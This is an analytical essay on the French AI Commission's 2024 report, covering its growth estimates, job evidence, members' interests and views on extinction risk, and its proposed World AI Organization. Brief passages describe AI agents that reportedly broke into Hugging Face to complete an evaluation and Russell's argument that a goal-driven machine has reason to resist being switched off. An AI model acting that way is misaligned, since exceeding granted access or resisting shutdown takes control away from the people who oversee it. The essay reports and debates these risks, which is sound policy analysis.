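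The arithmetic is correct, but the analogies are weaker. They depend on one technology having caused the whole acceleration, although Europe was still rebuilding after the First World War for part of the 1920s. They also cover only years of strong growth. American productivity growth fell to 1.0% a year between 2008 and 2017, which Aghion and Bunel blame partly on dominant companies that kept newcomers out.

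France also gained much less from digital technology than the United States. By the Commission's own figures, wealth per head rose by 14% in France and 29% in the United States between 2001 and 2022. Applying the American boom to France assumes that France will gain as much from AI as the United States gained from digital technology. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, expects a similar gap again. According to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted him in 2026, he estimates that AI will add up to one percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. At 0.3 points, the calculation above would give France about €93 billion.

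### Acemoglu's much smaller number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects far less even for the United States. He based his estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated shortly after the Commission reported, on the tasks people do at work rather than on past revolutions. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he estimates that AI will add 1.1% to 1.6% to American GDP over ten years.

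For productivity alone, Acemoglu's method multiplies four numbers. Aghion and Bunel kept the method and replaced three of them.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 57% | 57% |
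| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The first number differs by a factor of three, the second by about two, and the third by one and a half. These modest differences multiply to a roughly tenfold gap.

Aghion and Bunel are more convincing than Acemoglu on the second number. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of whether using AI for visual tasks would be cost-effective for American firms at current prices. Keeping it fixed for ten years assumes that AI won't get cheaper in that time. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, as they recently had, the share reaches about 50%.

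Their first number is harder to defend. It comes from a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that looked at human abilities, whereas two studies that looked at tasks directly put the share at just under a fifth. On labour savings, they included an experiment in which an AI assistant made programmers 55.8% more productive. Acemoglu had left it out because it covered only one narrowly defined task.

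Aghion and Bunel give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with Acemoglu's answer at the bottom. They call 0.68 their median, but it comes from one chosen combination of values, with exposure near the top of its range and savings at the top. Taking the middle of each range instead gives about 0.43. They add that 0.68 may be too low, because it leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas, or too high, because it ignores weak competition. Acemoglu warns that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, may do harm while still counting towards GDP.

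Later estimates have not settled the matter. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, reports that Anthropic used data on how people use its model Claude to arrive at 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. That estimate deserves some caution because it comes from an AI company's own customers, who presumably use the product where it helps most. Aghion and Bunel kept to their 0.8 to 1.3 points in a later newspaper article, *Ignore the doomsayers*. The Commission's figures are still plausible but optimistic, and it based a budget and a sense of urgency on them.

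### Companies that adopted AI

The growth estimate assumes that employment stays the same, so the Commission also had to consider whether AI would destroy jobs. It ran its own study using a survey by Insee, the French statistics office, comparing the 321 companies that first adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with the 897 that had not adopted it by 2020. Employment in the two groups had moved in parallel before adoption, but then grew faster among the adopters, mainly because they created new jobs. However, companies that used AI for marketing or administration cut jobs in intermediate administrative and commercial occupations.

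The Commission acknowledged the main weakness of this comparison, which is that an adopter may grow by taking customers from its rivals. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people, and one adopts AI and grows to 110 while the other shrinks to 85. The adopter has added ten jobs, but the two firms together employ five fewer people. In reply, the Commission cited an American study in which AI adoption was associated with higher employment across whole sectors.

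The Commission also admitted that its evidence was mostly about older kinds of AI. The data ended before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and one early study found that American freelancers lost both work and income after its release. The Commission didn't discuss whether companies adopt AI because they already expect to grow. Adopters and non-adopters followed parallel trends before 2018, which makes that less of a worry, but the pandemic began in the middle of the study period, and companies already investing in digital tools may have fared better during it.

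The Commission's other headline figure is that AI could directly replace only 5% of jobs in a country like France. This matches a study by the International Labour Organization, which found that 5.1% of jobs had high potential for automation and 13.4% had high potential for improvement. The IMF study, which used a fairly similar method, classed 60% of jobs as highly exposed and about half of those as open to automation, or roughly 30% of all jobs, six times the Commission's figure. The Commission reported both studies but used the lower number in its answer. When Aghion and Bunel later estimated growth, they used the IMF's 60%. The two uses are consistent, since exposure covers jobs that AI improves as well as jobs it replaces, but anyone who uses the IMF's figure to estimate the gains should also expect the disruption it implies.

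The Commission called such figures an upper bound because they assume that it pays to automate every task AI can do. But that bound holds only if AI's abilities don't improve, and the Commission predicted in section 1.12 that they would. It was also quick to dismiss a 2013 forecast that automation threatened 47% of American jobs within ten to twenty years. The Commission was right that the forecast relied too much on driverless vehicles, but in March 2024 the forecast period still had most of a decade left.

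The newer evidence is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable or grew. That fits the Commission's view that AI would not cause mass unemployment, but the Commission had also hoped AI would help the least experienced workers most.

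### China and the cost of waiting

The Commission used China as an example of what happens to a country that holds back innovation. It wrote that from the second half of the 17th century the Ming and Qing dynasties opposed foreign trade for fear of new technologies, and ordered people on the southern coast to move 18 miles inland. Chinese GDP per head was only 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France in the middle of that century, but it was a fifth of theirs two centuries later and a tenth by 1900. Foreign powers then imposed unequal treaties on the weakened empire.

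The Commission cited *Why Nations Fail*, a book by Acemoglu and James Robinson, for the policies themselves. The history is more complicated than this account. The Ming had lost Beijing in 1644, and the Qing cleared the coast in the 1660s mainly to cut off supplies to a rival force that held Taiwan. They let foreign trade resume in 1684, long before Britain had steam-powered factories to copy. India traded heavily with Britain and also fell behind.

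Even if the Commission's account of China is right, it describes a country that shut itself off for generations. The Commission conceded that few countries would do this today, and named North Korea as the exception. None of the people warning about extinction had proposed it. The pause letter called for a six-month halt to training in every country at once, and the Chinese example can't show how much economic harm that would do.

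The same chapter has a better comparison. The Commission found that industries producing or relying on digital technology accounted for almost all of the gap in growth between France and the United States from 1997 to 2006. France had been slow to adopt the technology but had not isolated itself, so the gap is evidence that slow adoption reduces growth.

However, adopting AI is different from building the most powerful models. The Commission's €250 to €420 billion gain comes from ordinary companies using AI, and most of them could use existing systems while laboratories waited for safety rules. Even if a pause had delayed all of these gains by six months, French GDP in 2034 would be €13 to €22 billion lower than the Commission forecast, about a twentieth of the gain, and the economy would reach the forecast level a few months late. An open-ended pause would cost much more.

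The fear of a downgrade makes better sense as an argument about rivals. If France alone stopped, it would lose ground to other countries and make the world hardly any safer. That is a good reason not to stop alone, but it has little force against a halt that every country observes. If every government reasons this way, none will slow down, even if they would all prefer to. The Commission also did not argue for speed regardless of the consequences. It wrote that avoiding China's fate "does not require us to seize AI with no compass". Its history is evidence against isolation, and its French data is evidence against slow adoption, but it offered no evidence that placing conditions on the most dangerous systems would lead to decline.

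### Growth against extinction

In November 2023, while the Commission was at work, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) considered how long people should keep using an AI that brings both growth and a risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* each year but also has a probability *δ* each year of killing everybody. After *T* years, consumption has multiplied by e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT).

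Running the AI for one more year adds *g* in consumption but brings an expected loss of *δ* times the value of the lives at stake. Charles Jones measures that value as *v*, the number of years of average consumption that a year of life is worth. Continuing is worthwhile as long as *v* is below *g*/*δ*. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6.

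If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, *g*/*δ* is 10. That is more than today's *v* of 6, so society should start using the AI. But as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so *v* rises. With a common assumption about how quickly this happens, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption compared with today's. It reaches 10 when *c* is 1.57, which takes four and a half years at 10% growth. Society should then switch the AI off. The total risk of extinction over those years is about 4%.

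The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If extra consumption loses its appeal more slowly, then under the same rule society should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and society should never start. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up" and presents the model as a way to see which assumptions matter.

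In a second version of the model, the risk comes only once, at the start. Under the same assumption as before, 10% growth then justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1%, since there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. This is a stronger case for speed than the Commission's, because a government has more reason to accept the risk if it expects AI to cure cancer than if it expects a larger GDP.

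Jones left out the option of waiting until safety research had reduced the danger. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds a choice of how long to pause. After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, the results included cases where some pause is best.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones himself went on to consider what reducing the danger would be worth. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Across simulations covering a wide range of assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Estimates of how much spending would reduce the risk are largely guesswork.

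These results count only people already alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on catastrophic risks, even without giving special weight to distant generations. For France, 1% of GDP would be about €27 billion a year, more than five times the €5 billion a year the Commission wanted for its entire plan, including governance.

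### The calculation the Commission did not make

The Commission had an expert in this kind of analysis in Aghion, who had already written about AI and growth with Jones. It would have needed a range of probabilities for a catastrophe and some view of how much slower development would reduce them. It would also have had to separate the growth that existing AI can deliver from the growth that requires more powerful and perhaps more dangerous systems, which its own estimate does not do.

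The report's own numbers allow a rough calculation. If the whole gain of 8% to 14% required more powerful AI, arrived at once and lasted, it would justify a one-time extinction risk of about 1.2% to 2%, using Jones's value of life and his common assumption. The gain would easily justify a risk of one in a thousand, but not a risk of 5%, the lower of the medians from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If existing systems could deliver most of the gain, the risk worth taking for the remainder would be smaller.

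All these inputs are uncertain, and France's choices would change the world's risk only slightly. But the Commission gave a range for growth despite uncertainty, and it drew a curve for AI's permanent effect on innovation even though it called the size of that effect "impossible to quantify". A similar range for the risk of extinction would have let readers see how small that risk had to be for the Commission's advice to hold.

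## Who wrote the report and what they believed

One co-chair of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission had spent his career studying economic growth, and none of the members specialised in AI safety. They included two well-known sceptics of catastrophic risk, Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, as well as a scientific director at Google. Élisabeth Borne's choice of members helps to explain what the Commission left out, but it does not fully account for the "No" in section 1.2. The members who have spoken about extinction gave different reasons for their views, and some of those reasons are better than the ones in the report.

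### Fifteen members, eight executives

| Member | Position while the Commission was at work |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist at the Collège de France |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board of the École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | Co-chair of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital matters |
| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director at Google |
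| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor at Université Paris-Saclay |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Digital trust officer at the sports retailer Decathlon and co-chair of an OECD group of AI experts |
| Bernard Charlès | Head of the software company Dassault Systèmes |
| Luc Julia | Chief scientific officer at Renault |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Co-founder and chief executive of Mistral AI |
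| Cédric O | Consultant and former secretary of state for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of PRAIRIE, an AI research institute in Paris |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | Official of the managers' branch of the CFDT, a trade union confederation |
| Martin Tisné | Board member of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Machine-learning researcher at Inria |

In his Shanghai slides, Varoquaux counted eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society, but didn't say who belonged in which group. The academics are presumably Aghion, Bensamoun, Ryl and Varoquaux. Salis-Madinier and Tisné fit best under civil society, and the third must be either Babinet or Bouverot, who had a long career in telecoms and digital security.

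Eight of the fifteen members were executives, enough to outvote the others, but their companies had different interests. Renault, a carmaker, and Decathlon, a sports retailer, buy AI more than they supply it. Only Google, Meta and Mistral were building large general-purpose models, and they were competing with one another.

A chart in the report lists between 22 and 25 people with expertise in each of five fields: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international affairs. None of the fields is safety or security. If the chart counts the thirty members and rapporteurs, the average person had expertise in nearly four of the five fields, which seems too high.

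The economists had close professional ties. Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, is known for his theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new companies and technologies drive out old ones. Simon Bunel, one of the rapporteurs, had written a book about creative destruction with him and Céline Antonin. Antonin Bergeaud, another regular co-author of Aghion's, supplied calculations for the report. When Bunel testified to members of parliament about AI and jobs two years after the report, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* listed his posts at the École normale supérieure, the Banque de France and an innovation laboratory at the Collège de France. Bouverot chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and Aghion taught at the Collège de France.

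An economist who starts from creative destruction will naturally worry that established companies or nervous governments will block something new. That worry appears in the Commission's growth estimate and its chapters on competition. The theory also includes harm, since old firms close and workers lose their jobs, but society survives and can compensate the losers. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, so economists who study it, as Charles Jones did, have to add it to the model deliberately.

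### How the Commission agreed its text

Bouverot told OPECST that the plenary sessions took place every Friday at the Collège de France. Both members and rapporteurs attended, and the Commission wrote that their "open, adversarial discussions" had made the work more objective.

The 600 or so hearings averaged more than twenty a week, so people with full-time jobs at Google or Renault can't have attended most of them. The rapporteurs, many of them civil servants, presumably handled a large share and passed on what they learned. The Commission also credited the 7,000 or so people who answered its online consultation with making its recommendations more timely, realistic and pragmatic, but did not say that they had influenced what it wrote about extinction.

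The Commission's phrase "majority consensus" is odd because a majority implies that some members disagreed, while a consensus suggests that nobody objected strongly. The report includes no dissenting note, so readers can't tell whether the members debated the sentences on extinction at length or accepted them without discussion.

The Commission has not published who drafted sections 1.2 and 1.12, what earlier versions looked like, or whether anyone voted on them. Either section could have been written by a member, a rapporteur, or the two general rapporteurs, Arno Amabile and Cyprien Canivenc, who coordinated the writing.

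The text offers a few clues to who wrote it. Much of section 1.12, including its points about personal assistants, gradual progress and Moravec's paradox, matches what LeCun had been saying in public for years. Section 1.2 compares AI with earlier inventions, whose dangers were partly imaginary, and Varoquaux's slides make the same comparison. But the thirty people involved talked every Friday for half a year and would probably have picked up one another's phrases, and Varoquaux was summarising the Commission's work anyway. The resemblances show whose views the text suited, and perhaps whose influence was strongest, but they don't identify an author.

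### What the chairs told parliament

Neither chair spoke about extinction or loss of control at the hearing of 26 March 2024, but nobody asked them about either, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought. Their opening remarks are better evidence because they chose the subjects themselves.

Aghion named two fears, that AI would destroy jobs on a massive scale by making people redundant in more and more tasks, and that it would concentrate power and wealth in a few hands. He contrasted these with the hope that AI would lift France out of sluggish growth. Later in the hearing he said that countries which had stood aside from past technological revolutions had ended up poorer and dominated by others. He thought the great risk was missing out on AI, and he wanted all parties to treat it as a national cause, like defence.

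Aghion told OPECST that AI could speed up research because it can handle complex problems and improve itself. For people who worry about an intelligence explosion, this ability to improve itself is the main reason for alarm. Aghion was thinking of AI as a tool that generates ideas for its owners, and generates more of them as it improves. The worry arises only if one asks who is still checking the tool after it has improved itself several times. He didn't address that question, and no member of parliament asked him about it.

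Bouverot said that AI, "like any technology", carries risks, and singled out the societal and environmental ones. She described her attitude as reasoned optimism. When a senator asked about faked videos, she suggested marking AI-generated footage, punishing fraud and teaching children from nursery school on to be critical of images. These are sensible answers to misuse, which was what the senator had asked about, but they would do little about a system that its own developers could not correct.

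*Introduction to French AI Policy* (2024), a profile of French policymakers, likewise describes Bouverot as mainly concerned about bias, discrimination and concentrated power. Its author had worked with the French government on AI governance since January 2024 and said they were more confident in the facts than in the interpretations. Given these priorities, Bouverot may think extinction very unlikely, or she may just as well never have looked into it closely.

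### LeCun's two reasons

LeCun has given two independent reasons for dismissing the danger. He thinks that current methods will not produce machines as intelligent as people, and that such machines would not seek power if they existed.

LeCun gave the second reason in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people associate intelligence with a desire to dominate because humans have both. They attributed this desire to evolution, since social animals that fought for rank often left more offspring. Engineers design machines for other purposes, so in their view a machine can be highly intelligent without wanting to rule anyone.

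This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots. Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute consulted on the pause letter, replied that the danger does not depend on that instinct. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. LeCun answered that engineers would give the machine other objectives, such as obeying people and not hurting them, and would improve these safeguards with experience. The dispute is then about whether such safeguards would work in a system much more capable than the people who wrote them. Nobody had shown in 2019 that they would, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 apparently did so just to complete an evaluation.

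LeCun, a member of the Commission, had published a reply to the argument about unintended goals that had alarmed other researchers, but the Commission used none of it. Section 1.2 would have been stronger with two paragraphs of his reasoning instead of the example of the railway passengers, and readers could have judged whether they believed it.

LeCun's other reason is that artificial general intelligence might not arrive in his lifetime. He said this in February 2026, according to *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ on the AI summit in New Delhi. He argued that today's systems lack the "world models" they would need to reason properly. A world model is an internal picture of how things behave, which lets a person predict, for example, that a pushed glass will fall. He regards today's systems as amplifiers of human intelligence.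 The newspaper also reports that he had earlier called claims of existential risk complete nonsense and warned that they could serve as a pretext for rules that protect already powerful companies.

LeCun's forecast has not changed much since. He had left Meta by the time of the New Delhi summit, and in September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. This is only weak evidence against the idea that he was repeating his employer's line in 2024, because he left to start a company that builds world models, and investors will find that company more attractive if they agree that language models are a dead end.

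Luc Julia, who helped to create the voice assistant Siri, is sceptical, first, of the word "intelligence". In 2019 he published a book whose title means "Artificial intelligence does not exist". He considers AI systems to be tools that people design and control, each good at certain jobs. His objection to the word has some merit, since ordinary software is sometimes sold as AI. But it doesn't show that the systems are safe, and whether people will keep control of them is the point in dispute.

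### Mensch's changing reasons

Mensch's conclusion has stayed the same since the report appeared, but his reasons have changed. In April 2024, a month after publication, he told the New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was talk of creating God, and that he did not believe in AGI because he was a firm atheist. Jorion (2024) quoted the remark on his blog, wrote that it was perfectly reasonable not to believe in a God who does not exist yet, and suggested interviewing Mensch again when the time came. Hogg (2025) quoted the interview in Fortune ten months after it appeared.

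By February 2026 Mensch was questioning the motives of people who warned about extreme AI risks. At the New Delhi summit, Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A few weeks earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published a long essay on the dangers of advanced systems. When Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about such warnings on 20 February, he replied, "These are mostly distraction tactics." Le Monde published the interview as *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He said the real danger in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports that he compared ChatGPT and Grok to potential instruments of thought control, and pointed out that the people who hold these instruments are the ones talking about catastrophe. He also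 called the extreme risks science fiction.

Even if Altman and Amodei want to distract the public, as Mensch claims, they could still be right about the risk. The risk Mensch emphasizes is also closer to the one he rejects than he acknowledged. A system that could sway how millions of people vote would have one of the abilities that make loss of control frightening, whether it served its owner or pursued a goal its owner had not intended.

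In May 2026, just after Mistral announced that it was working on AGI, the news agency AFP asked Mensch whether the industry might create an AI that escaped control and endangered humanity. He gave a testable argument that this made strictly no sense, because companies always run their models in places where they can unplug them (Boursorama, *IA et défense*, 2026). His change of mind about AGI may be smaller than it seems, since he described the aim as building the most intelligent systems possible so that they would be as useful as possible to companies, which is less than creating God. But now that Mistral is trying to build AGI, his reassurance depends on companies being able to switch it off, which didn't matter while he doubted that AGI would ever exist.

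The off switch is a protection, and cutting off access eventually stopped the Hugging Face agents. It works if the operators notice in time, know where the system is running, and can manage without it. Some computer worms have circulated for years because the owners of the infected machines, who could have unplugged them, didn't know the worms were there.

Mistral's own plans make the second condition harder to meet. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* reports that the company intends to release the parameters of its new model, Mistral Large 4, on 26 October 2026. Mensch says the model can work on its own for hours and hours. Once the parameters are released, Mistral will not be able to switch off other people's copies. The risk may well be acceptable for a model of this strength, but the argument that "we" can always unplug it no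 longer applies, because no single group will control every copy.

In response to the breaches of 2026, Mensch said that the American safety debate had served as cover for some of his competitors' negligence, as quoted in Developpez's *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales* (2026). He also said that systems with many tools are very dynamic and may do things nobody expects, and he wanted companies to focus on containing and monitoring their agents. In another interview with France Inter on 8 October, he blamed the recent incidents on faults in design and supervision, according to ABC Color's *Mistral AI alerta de riesgo de concentración en IA* (2026).

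This is Mensch's most interesting position, because he concedes part of what the worried researchers say. He accepts that agents behave in ways their developers did not intend and that existing supervision failed to stop them, but he denies that this shows they can act independently of their developers. The argument for loss of control does not depend on their having that capacity in any deep sense. It depends on a capable system with the wrong goal and a developer who fails to supervise it properly, and Mensch had just described milder versions of both. He disagrees with the researchers about whether good engineering can keep pace. He may be right, since a careful company can avoid many mistakes that a careless one makes, but then a good deal would depend on whether the careless companies also have the most powerful models.

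In the same interview he said that the idea of AI destroying humanity meant nothing, and that it was certainly not the major risk today. According to Journal du Net, he thinks the major risk is that two or three companies will export a technology that creates most of the world's growth, leaving Europe dependent on the United States. The Commission had ranked the risks in nearly the same way two and a half years earlier.

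### Members with other concerns

Varoquaux told his Shanghai audience that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depends on what society does with it. That is true of any tool that does what its users want, but people who fear loss of control doubt that AI will remain such a tool. Varoquaux did include "critical emergent behavior" in his list of systemic risks, but he gave more time to the resources AI consumes. His slides show the computation used to train the largest models overtaking what the biggest supercomputer can do in a day. He also called the growth in everyday use unsustainable because rising demand cancels out the gains from better hardware. If he is right, cost and electricity needs may slow progress before anyone has to decide to slow it.

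Cédric O was best known in the debate for advocating lighter European rules on general-purpose AI. The report records no disagreement from Tisné or Salis-Madinier, although both came from outside the technology companies. Tisné went on to lead the track on AI for the public good at the summit that Bouverot organised in Paris in February 2025, and *Introduction to French AI Policy* found no sign that any of the summit's lead organisers expected a catastrophe from AI in the coming years. As a trade unionist, Salis-Madinier would naturally be concerned with what happens to people at work. The Commission gave that subject a great deal of space and made dialogue between employers and workers the "cornerstone" of its plans for using AI.

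### The conflict-of-interest charge

The Commission is open to the charge that the government took advice about AI from people who sell it. LeCun, Barral and Mensch worked for developers of large models, and all three companies stood to lose from strict limits on such models. Two of the three had built part of their reputation on open models, which the Commission judged to pose no significant additional risk. According to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, Cédric O had invested in Mistral and had worked to loosen the European AI Act's rules for general-purpose systems, while Mistral lobbied to have such rules removed. Negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, about halfway through the Commission's work. Nobody on the Commission specialised in existential risk, the risk these companies would have found most inconvenient.

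The Commission described itself as independent and said its members sat in a personal capacity, for their expertise. The report's section on method defines this independence as independence from the executive and from parliament. It does not mention companies, declarations of interest or members withdrawing from discussions that affected their employers. Sitting in a personal capacity meant that Mensch did not speak for Mistral, but his shares still gave him a financial interest in the company. Two weeks after the report came out, Bouverot told OPECST about a new institute for research on AI and society, and stressed that it was fully independent of the big technology companies. She evidently valued such independence in research on the risks of AI.

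There are better answers to the charge that industry captured the Commission. One is that few people outside the companies had ever built a large model, so a commission without any such people would have had to get its technical advice second-hand from those same companies. Another is that the Commission's proposals on competition and on disclosing training data would have constrained Google and Meta, the American members' employers.

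Mistral stood to gain more from the report, which called for a €10 billion investment fund to build a French AI industry, a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France to develop their models, easier access to data, and support for open models. Few companies were as well placed as Mistral to benefit from all four, and two members of the Commission had money in it. That doesn't show that they wrote these proposals or that the proposals are bad. The government had asked the Commission to help put France at the forefront of AI, and any fifteen people with that mandate would probably have recommended helping France's leading AI company. But the overlap between the members' investments and the proposals is close enough that the Commission should have explained how it had handled it.

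Company interests are a poor predictor of what people say about extinction risk. The head of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, while a Google scientist sat on the Commission that played down the risk. Mensch worked at DeepMind until May 2023, the month its head signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all sell access to models, but their chief executives take opposing positions on the risk.

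Mensch turns the conflict-of-interest charge against the companies that warn about AI's dangers. He told France Inter that companies that have spent enormous sums on their models would like less competition, so it suits them to say that the technology is too dangerous for anyone else to deploy. That incentive is real, but a smaller rival that gives its models away also benefits when people believe the danger is small. His theory also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell signed, among them academic researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Joseph Sifakis.

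### Interests and arguments

A person's word is less informative when they have an interest in the matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous and asks an impartial expert, who calls safe technologies safe 90% of the time and dangerous ones safe 30% of the time. If the expert says "safe", the reader's estimate should fall to about 3.6%. If the expert instead makes money from the technology, and calls it safe 95% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't, the same answer should lower the estimate only to about 8.6%. The interested expert's answer is much weaker evidence, but it still gives the reader no reason to think that the technology is dangerous.

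The Commission members' financial interests are a reason to discount only the claims that readers have to take on trust. Readers can consider for themselves LeCun's question of whether a machine without an evolutionary past would resist being switched off, or Mensch's question of who can unplug a model once it is on ten thousand computers. The quality of these arguments doesn't depend on who made them. The Commission's statement that an existential threat was hypothetical and might never materialise is more open to this discount. The Commission gave no estimate and almost no reasoning for it, so its weight depended on the standing of the people who signed it, and readers were entitled to know what those people owned.

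Interests can also influence which questions people think to ask, which is harder to detect because nothing in the text is wrong. The Commission examined in detail how American companies might come to dominate AI, but not how a developer, French or American, might fail to control its own system. Mistral's interests would produce that pattern, but so would the government's mandate, or six months of meetings without anyone who studied loss of control professionally. A single safety researcher would probably have noticed that the footnote in section 1.2 cited the wrong letter, and would surely have objected that the experts' warning was about future systems.

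*Introduction to French AI Policy* put France's AI safety community at about twenty people in 2024. Its author doubted that the French government was impervious to arguments about catastrophic risk, and suspected that barely anyone had tried to present them. That would explain why the commission's report carries no objection from its academic and civil society members, which the conflict-of-interest charge can't explain. By Varoquaux's count, they made up seven of the fifteen members, and most of them had no model to sell.

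## The safeguards the report proposed and what became of them

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission called the existential threat hypothetical but asked for two safeguards in case it became real. At the end of section 1.2, it wrote that France must be able to evaluate the most advanced AI systems, to anticipate new risks, and must have "the governance to respond to them" at home and abroad. Section 2.3 (pages 111 to 119) describes both safeguards.

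### A World AI Organization

The Commission counted at least fifty international AI initiatives, most of them involving France, but thought they didn't amount to governance. They produced non-binding studies, declarations and recommendations, and none had the resources or legitimacy to do more. The Commission therefore proposed a World AI Organization with its own treaty, and wanted countries to set it up at the AI summit France was due to host.

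The organisation would set binding standards for AI systems and for how auditors examine them. It would also assess scientific knowledge of AI and its effects, as the United Nations' IPCC does for climate change, and choose priorities for projects of worldwide public interest. States and intergovernmental organisations would hold half the seats. The other half would go to individual researchers and to individuals from private bodies that serve the general interest, companies, and "territories", which presumably means regions and cities. The Commission reasoned that only states can conclude and enforce treaties, but that very large private companies do much of the research, so an organisation of states alone would be incomplete.

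The proposal went well beyond what governments had promised at Bletchley Park. Under binding standards, no country would have to slow down alone, because every country would have to meet the same ones.

The Commission did not give the details needed to judge whether the organisation could prevent a loss of control. It did not say what the standards would require of the most powerful models, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen to those who did not. It also did not propose a right to inspect models before release or a power to stop their training. Sam Altman wanted to model an AI body on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants. The Commission considered comparisons with energy and climate but found them insufficient, and wrote that AI "cannot conform to a previous model".

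The IPCC is also an awkward template for giving early warning. It reviews published research, and its full assessments appear every six or seven years. The best evidence about a new AI model is usually held by the company that built it, and a better model may replace it within months.

States would pay half of the organisation's costs and the other members the rest. Researchers and charities have little money, so companies would presumably pay most of the members' half and would then be funding the body that regulated them. The Commission partly anticipated this problem and suggested giving the work on audit standards to a separate, largely autonomous body with guarantees of impartiality. It also kept the organisation apart from a proposed International Fund for Public Interest AI, which would have about €500 million a year, so that the same people would not both set rules and award grants.

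### France's place between the others

The Commission described the November 2023 British summit in a box on why France should host the new organisation. It wrote that the summit "saw discourses based on existential risks prevail", while France had recognised AI's risks but also emphasised its benefits. It thought the French position "could help build a space of international convergence" and presented France as a possible "point of equilibrium" between the United States and China.

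The description of the British summit was therefore part of an argument for France as the country in the middle. That argument was stronger if the summit looked more one-sided than its declaration was.

The French position still rested on a sensible diplomatic idea. A government with no large AI company of its own has little reason to join an organisation that discusses only hypothetical catastrophes, but it might join one that also offered something useful. The Commission proposed that everyone investing heavily in computing power should commit 1% of it to developing countries. An organisation that many countries had joined for its benefits could later have agreed on rules for dangerous systems.

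### What the evaluators would look for

In Section 1.2, the Commission called for evaluation of "the most advanced AI systems". Eighty-five pages later, it returned to evaluation but wrote mostly about ordinary products. The failures it listed were invented facts, sexist answers, leaks of confidential data, child abuse images and threats against users. It wanted evaluators to measure reliability, social bias and environmental impact, particularly where AI affects health, policing or recruitment. It also repeated the aim of anticipating new risks, but by this it meant monitoring "the performance and biases of AI systems over time".

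Most of this work would serve the European AI Act, which was close to adoption. The Act requires companies to show that a high-risk system meets its requirements before they put it on the market. The Commission wanted France to appoint supervisors sector by sector and give them shared testing resources, with support from independent auditors. For example, it argued that an X-ray machine that uses AI has to be as safe as any other X-ray machine, so the authority that already understands medical equipment should supervise it. The Commission also hoped clear standards would help companies, since many markets might stay closed to AI if nobody could tell whether a product worked.

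The Commission advised against putting one authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", in charge of applying the whole Act. It thought this would make the French system less resilient and keep the sector authorities from developing their own expertise.

That is a good argument about regulating X-ray machines, but the phrase "AI Safety Office" blurs the difference between a regulator, which decides whether companies may sell a product, and a safety institute, which studies what the most powerful models can do and needs no authority over the market. France could have divided regulation among a dozen authorities and still had one team to study the most advanced models.

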